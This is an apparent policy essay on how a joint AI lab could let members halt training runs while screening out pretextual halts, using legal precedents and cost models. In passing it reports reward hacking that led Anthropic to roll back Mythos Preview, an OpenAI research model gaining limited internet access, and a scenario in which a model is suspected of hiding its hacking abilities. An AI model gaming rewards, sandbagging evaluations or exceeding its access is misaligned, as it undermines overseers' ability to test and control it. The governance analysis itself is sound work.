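In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two previously unannounced delays to its development. Perez reports that in February the company rolled back the training of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after discovering reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In April it froze the environments used for production reinforcement learning.

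OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This followed its two-week pause in August.

| Stoppage in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February rollback of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Training |
| April freeze | Anthropic | Training environments |
| June directive | The US government | Use of two released models |
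| GPT-5.6 delay, June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request | Release |
| Restrictions on Astra, August | OpenAI | Some internal activities, while development continued |
| Two-week pause, August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation |

Pretext is a smaller worry in these self-imposed cases because the company that orders the halt bears the delay. If a rival needs about a year to catch up, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up about 3 per cent of that time. A company might still cite safety to look responsible or to hide a technical failure, but it would lose time to its competitors. A member of a joint lab could gain from a halt, so the companies' record is weak evidence of how often members would abuse the right to call one.

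A developer that judges itself is more likely to stop too little. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved Astra to isolated test environments, but it kept developing the model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached the Critical level, but the company itself decided whether the rule it had written applied.

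An outside government that unilaterally halts training may do so too readily because it doesn't bear the losses that may make a developer hesitate to stop. The members of a joint lab would be in both positions at different times, as owners that want the model and as governments that fear what their partners might do with it.

A stop itself can be very fast. OpenAI's 35-second cut-off is one example, and Anthropic withdrew Fable less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter. If a joint lab's equipment worked as quickly as OpenAI's is meant to, the screener would cause almost all the delay in a screened halt.

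Training can also stop without anyone ordering it. In September, Amodei proposed that developers agree on capability checkpoints, levels that no lab would train beyond until it had met stated conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. If a joint lab adopted it, training would stop by default at each level and resume only after a review. If restarting required a member's consent, that member could delay it by refusing to agree that the lab had met the conditions, without having to invent an emergency.

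## Can a halt take effect at once and still be screened?

The June directive worked much like a provisional halt, since Anthropic's models went offline within hours and the review took place while they were off. But the government had no deadline for justifying the stop, and the stop would not have lapsed if the government had stayed silent. Under a provisional halt in a joint lab, one member could stop a training run, but the run would resume unless the halt passed a check by a deadline.

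Because training is paused during the review, reviewers can take days, whereas someone screening the halt beforehand would have hours. But every halt called on a pretext also stops training for those few days.

Suppose the first days of a wrongly honoured halt do 5 per cent of its full harm, D, and the slower check wrongly ends only 2 per cent of needed halts. Out of 1,000 halts in the base case, the reviewers end 720 of the 900 pretextual ones and avoid 95 per cent of D each time, or 684 D in total. They also end two of the 100 needed halts, for a loss of 2 L. This is better than honouring every halt as long as L/D is below 342. The equivalent threshold for prior screening is 72.

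If f is the share of D lost before the review ends, and a is now the share of needed halts that the reviewers wrongly end, the break-even ratio is

L/D = (1 − s)b(1 − f)/(sa)

The provisional halt is also better than prior screening whenever L/D is above 4.5, because it loses an extra 36 D on the 720 pretextual halts but saves eight needed ones. The threshold would be lower if the calculation allowed for danger striking during the earlier check.

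Most of the improvement depends on reviewers using the extra time to make fewer mistakes. If they still ended 10 per cent of needed halts, the break-even ratio would be only 68, and at 5 per cent it would be 137. Reviewers have an advantage over a prior screener because the model they are testing stays the same from one day to the next, but they would still have to guess what further training would do to it.

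Halts that are easy to order may also be abused more often. If members ordered three times as many pretextual halts as they would under prior screening, the provisional halt would be better only if L/D exceeded about 59. A lab might therefore want a penalty for abuse as well as a check.

### Why use a check and a penalty together?

In Shavell's model of accidents, people know how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the range. A single safety standard therefore requires too much care from the least dangerous people and too little from the most dangerous. Liability gives each person a reason to take care in proportion to their own risk, but this incentive is weaker when some harms never lead to lawsuits and some damages go unpaid. When the regulator uses both, the standard sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous people to take more.

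In his example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator relying on a standard alone would require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If people have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because nearly everyone spends more than that anyway. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance of a lawsuit, it is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, liability is too weak to push anyone above the standard, so the best standard is again $86.12.

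In a joint lab, care would mean that a member verifies a danger is real before it stops its partners' run. If fear of a penalty already makes members do most of this verification, the lab can require less evidence at the check and will block fewer needed halts. But if an inquiry exposes only 5 per cent of pretexts, the lab is closer to Shavell's last case and has to rely almost entirely on the check.

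Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also concluded that a prior standard should be lower when liability applies too, but for a different reason. In their model, companies can pay and victims do sue, but a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, and it cannot be sure in advance how much care that is.

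The working paper Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) shows that uncertainty about how much care a court will demand can lead companies to take too little care or too much. If they have almost no idea what the court will demand, a little more care hardly changes their chance of having to pay, so they take too little. They take too much if they can predict the court's demand fairly well, because a little more care then makes them almost safe from liability.

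A minimum standard rules out the lowest levels of care that a court might have required. Companies then expect courts to require more, so they take more care, often more than the minimum. If the regulator set the minimum at the ideal level, companies would overshoot it. The regulator should therefore set it lower and rely on fear of liability to raise care to the ideal level. If that fear already makes companies too careful, any minimum that affects them makes matters worse.

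In a joint lab, a member that was too careful would wait until it was nearly certain a training run was dangerous before halting it. If the lab's penalties already scare members into waiting, the lab should not also require a demanding check.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed a gap in the mathematics in a comment on the article. The proofs work if, for instance, courts award the average harm expected from such an accident rather than the actual harm, and the chance of an accident does not depend on how the court will see the case. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that the earlier models relied on enforcement errors that never go away. He showed that differences in wealth could justify using both liability and regulation without such errors. Lasting errors are a realistic assumption for a joint lab, because investigators will often be unable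 to establish a member's motive.

These models support combining a check with a penalty, but they do not show when the check should happen. In all of them, the regulator sets its standard before the activity begins, and nobody has to decide whether to stop a dangerous activity already under way.

### Orders that come before the hearing

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order against someone without first notifying them or hearing their response. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also describe any attempts to notify the other side and explain why the court should not require notice.

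The order must state the date and hour of issue and explain why the harm is irreparable. According to the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer one.

According to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the applicant must also press its case at a hearing on a longer injunction, or the judge must dissolve the order. The court must hold that hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost all its other business. The other side can ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the court allows.

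A joint lab could copy most of this, but a judge who has heard only one side must still approve a restraining order before it takes effect. The procedure is therefore a quick prior check followed by a fuller one, which is not quite the same as a provisional halt.

Emergency surveillance is a closer parallel to a halt that takes effect at once and is still screened. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the US government normally needs an order from a special court before it can tap the phone of a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the tap first, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the tap must end when the government has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application or seven days have passed, whichever comes first.

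If the court never approves an emergency wiretap, the government generally cannot use or disclose what it learned about Americans, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. This reduces the reward for inventing an emergency. A joint lab could not restore lost training time, but it could delay the offending member's access to the finished model by the length of the halt.

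Congress extended the deadline for emergency surveillance from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001, and to seven days in 2008. A lab's members might ask for similar extensions, especially if reviewers kept needing more time.

Perez proposes letting a public agency issue emergency orders to companies that supply computing power, host models or connect AI agents to their tools. An order could require them to interrupt a specified activity where this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons and expire after a short period, unless the agency renewed it on fresh evidence that it was still necessary. It would also set the conditions for resuming the activity and name who could certify that they had been met. Anyone affected would have access to prompt review.

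The proposal deals with AI agents already in use, and the agency would not own a share of the system it was stopping. The proposal's rules on renewal and resumption would still suit a training halt, because a member would have to say early on what would persuade it to let the run continue.

### One halt, from hour 0 to day 14

Under the illustrative rules below, each halt is reviewed by a panel of three outside experts appointed before training begins. The burden of proof rises in stages, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme of increasingly senior sign-off, but the reviewers are not the member's superiors.

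| Time | What the member must provide | Who checks it | If it fails | Penalty still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A signed order naming the danger and saying why it cannot wait | A duty officer, who confirms only that the order is authentic | The run continues | Yes, for a false statement |
| Hour 24 | The evidence, or a sworn summary if the source is secret | The duty officer, who confirms only that it has arrived | The halt lapses | Yes, for a false statement |
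| Day 3 | A specific danger that could be real and that tests could help confirm or rule out | The panel, after hearing both sides | Training resumes | Yes, for false statements or withheld evidence |
| Day 14 | Enough remaining risk to justify months of delay | The panel, after joint tests | Training resumes | If the halt passes, only for fabricated evidence |

Suppose a member's evaluators notice on a Monday morning that the model has become much worse at a set of hacking tests. They suspect it is hiding its abilities. The member orders a halt at noon, and engineers save a checkpoint and lock the logs. By noon on Tuesday, the member has handed over its test results.

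On Thursday the other members tell the panel that a software fault explains the low scores. The panel cannot tell who is right, so it keeps the run stopped and asks evaluators from both sides to repeat the tests on copies of the checkpoint, using the idle chips. By day 14 the evaluators have found and fixed the fault and the scores have returned to normal, so training resumes. The member that halted the run faces no penalty, because it told the truth and shared its evidence.

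If the tests had instead revealed hidden abilities, the panel could have extended the halt for, say, 60 days and set conditions for resuming. The member would then have had the full protection that Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument supports, unless it had fabricated evidence.

The burden rises because each decision allows a longer halt. Suppose that missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false halt of six months, and that the harm from a halt grows in proportion to its length. On day 3, the panel is deciding on 11 more days, or about 6 per cent of six months. Continuing the halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.06 per cent. On day 14, the panel is deciding on the rest of the six months, so the threshold is close to the earlier 1 per cent.

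A panel could not measure a risk of 0.06 per cent, so on day 3 it should ask little more than whether the danger is specific and plausible.

The lab could put the burden of proof on the members that want to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. This is sensible when a project chooses to move to a more dangerous stage, but she says that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If every halt triggered that requirement, a member with a pretext might be able to stop the run indefinitely. A joint lab could instead ask for safety cases at planned stages and make members justify unplanned halts.

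The timeline also provides a rough check on the 5 per cent figure for the loss in the first days. If half of the pretextual halts that the panel catches end on day 3 and half on day 14, they last 8.5 days on average, a little under 5 per cent of six months.

### When a few days are enough

A member that only needs a short delay will not care if the panel later rejects its halt. It might want to push a training run past an election or an investment decision, or let its own industry announce a result first. The case for a provisional halt is weaker when more of the damage happens in the first days.

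| Share of D lost before the review ends | Prior screening is best when L/D is | A provisional halt is best when L/D is | Honouring every halt is best when L/D is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 4.5 | 4.5 to 342 | Above 342 |
| 20% | Below 18 | 18 to 288 | Above 288 |
| 50% | Below 45 | 45 to 180 | Above 180 |
| 80% | Below 72 | Never strictly best | Above 72 |

On these figures, the provisional halt has some use as long as less than 80 per cent of the damage happens in the first days. Few pretexts would do that much damage so early, because a false alarm usually has to last for weeks to help a rival catch up. For those that did, the lab would have to rely on the penalty, or accept the loss so that halts can take effect immediately.

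An outsider could exploit the same weakness by stealing a member's credentials. Perez warns that giving more people authority to stop a system creates more chances to impersonate one of them, so the system has to verify each order. For example, two officials in the member's capital could each hold half of a code, which would delay a genuine halt by minutes at most if both were always on call.

Several members could also prolong a short stop by halting one after another. If nine members each stopped the run for 14 days, they would delay it by 126 days, more than a third of the year a rival might need to catch up. Even if the panel rejected every halt on day 3, they would delay it by 27 days.

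A shared limit on the total number of stopped days would prevent this, but a hostile member could use up all the days and leave its partners with no immediate stop when they needed one. It would be safer to give each member its own allowance of, say, three days a year in which it could halt the run without the panel's approval. After that, it would need approval before the chips stopped. A hostile member could then waste only its own days, and nine hostile members acting together could stop the run for at most 27 days a year unless the panel found at least one of their warnings plausible.

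### When the reviewers want the model

The other members may be impatient to restart the run, so a panel that answered to them would wrongly end more needed halts and could undo most of the benefit of stopping first. If the share of needed halts it wrongly ended rose from 2 to 20 per cent, the break-even ratio would fall from 342 to 34, and honouring every halt would be better over a much wider range of ratios.

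In both legal models, the judge who hears the case has no stake in the business that the order interrupts. A joint lab could choose its panel by lot from a list of experts that every member had accepted, with deputies to cover absences. The panel would still depend on the lab's staff for access to the model, so the member that ordered the halt should be able to run its own tests on the checkpoint.

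The lab would also need a rule for what happens if the panel never meets. Restraining orders and emergency wiretaps expire if the court does nothing. If a lab copied that rule, partners could end a halt by keeping the panel from meeting. But the member that ordered the halt would have a reason to delay the meeting if the halt lasted until the panel met. The lab could reduce both temptations by appointing the panel before the run, keeping it on duty throughout, and letting two of its three members decide.

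### The drilling ban that came back

A member whose halt had failed screening could order another. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the US government did something similar with a ban on oil drilling.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted almost three months. On 28 May, the Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells, which stopped work on 33 wells and froze applications for new ones. Hornbeck, which ran supply ships for the industry, sued along with about 40 other companies.

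The department said in its safety report that seven experts had peer-reviewed the recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month moratorium. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium, finding that the department had probably failed to justify it properly.

That same day, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Six days after the ruling, a senior official told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming. One representative took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting work that the new order would stop again. On 12 July, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and replaced it with another of the same scope, supported by a fuller explanation and more evidence.

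So for 20 days the moratorium did not bind the companies, but they had little reason to use that time. In September the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal because the order that Feldman had blocked was no longer in effect. Salazar lifted the second moratorium in October, a few weeks early.

Feldman held the department in contempt on 2 February 2011, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). He wrote that each step the government took after his injunction "showcases its defiance", as JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011) reported. He later approved an award of about $530,000 in legal fees and costs.

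The appeals court overturned the contempt finding and the award in April 2013, by two votes to one. Southwick agreed that the department had meant to restore the moratorium from the moment it lost. But Feldman had issued the injunction because the department failed to explain itself, and the injunction did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. The companies would have had a stronger case if it had. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision could encourage people to find creative ways around court orders.

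The department may well have been sincere, since a huge spill had just shown that deepwater drilling could be dangerous. A government with a real warning should have a chance to improve a badly prepared case. So a joint lab should not ban second attempts, but it could state in each rejection that no member, whether or not it ordered the first halt, may stop the same run over the same danger without the panel's consent.

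A member with new evidence could still order an immediate stop, so someone would have to decide quickly what counted as new. The Interior Department cited 618 new documents to support its second moratorium, but Feldman observed that papers available before the first moratorium had anticipated nearly everything in the second order. A lab's duty officer could disregard the volume of evidence and ask whether it existed when the member ordered its first halt, and whether the member could have presented it then.

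A lab can also restart more easily than a drilling company can, so engineers would lose little by resuming training even if another halt followed. The lab should require them to resume as soon as the panel rejects a halt. Otherwise, the threat of another halt could keep the chips idle.

### Screening only members that have abused the right

Most of these precautions burden every member because of what a few might do. The lab could instead let halts take effect at once, and require prior approval only from a member that an inquiry found had abused the right, for perhaps two years. That member could still raise an alarm, and its partners would lose less protection than if it had no right to halt at all.

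Taking away a member's power to halt a run immediately would work mainly as a deterrent. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt, and error rates are the same as before, requiring approval beforehand is better than allowing a provisional halt only for a member whose halts are needed less than about one time in 100. Few governments would be that unreliable. Losing the power might still worry a government that feared its partners' next model, but not one that planned to abuse the power only once.

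Findings of abuse would also be rare. If each pretextual halt has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, a member would get away with 19 on average before the lab caught it. Some findings would be wrong. If half of all halts were pretextual and the inquiry wrongly found abuse in 1 per cent of the genuine ones, one finding in six would be against an honest member.

The lab could count a member's rejected halts instead of judging its motives. But if the panel rejected every halt where it found no danger, then on the earlier figures it would reject two halts in a row from about 90 per cent of members that always acted on a pretext, and from 49 per cent of those that were always sincere. Because so many sincere members would be affected, the consequence would have to be mild. After two rejections, the lab could still let the member's halts take effect immediately but hold the first hearing on day 1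 instead of day 3.
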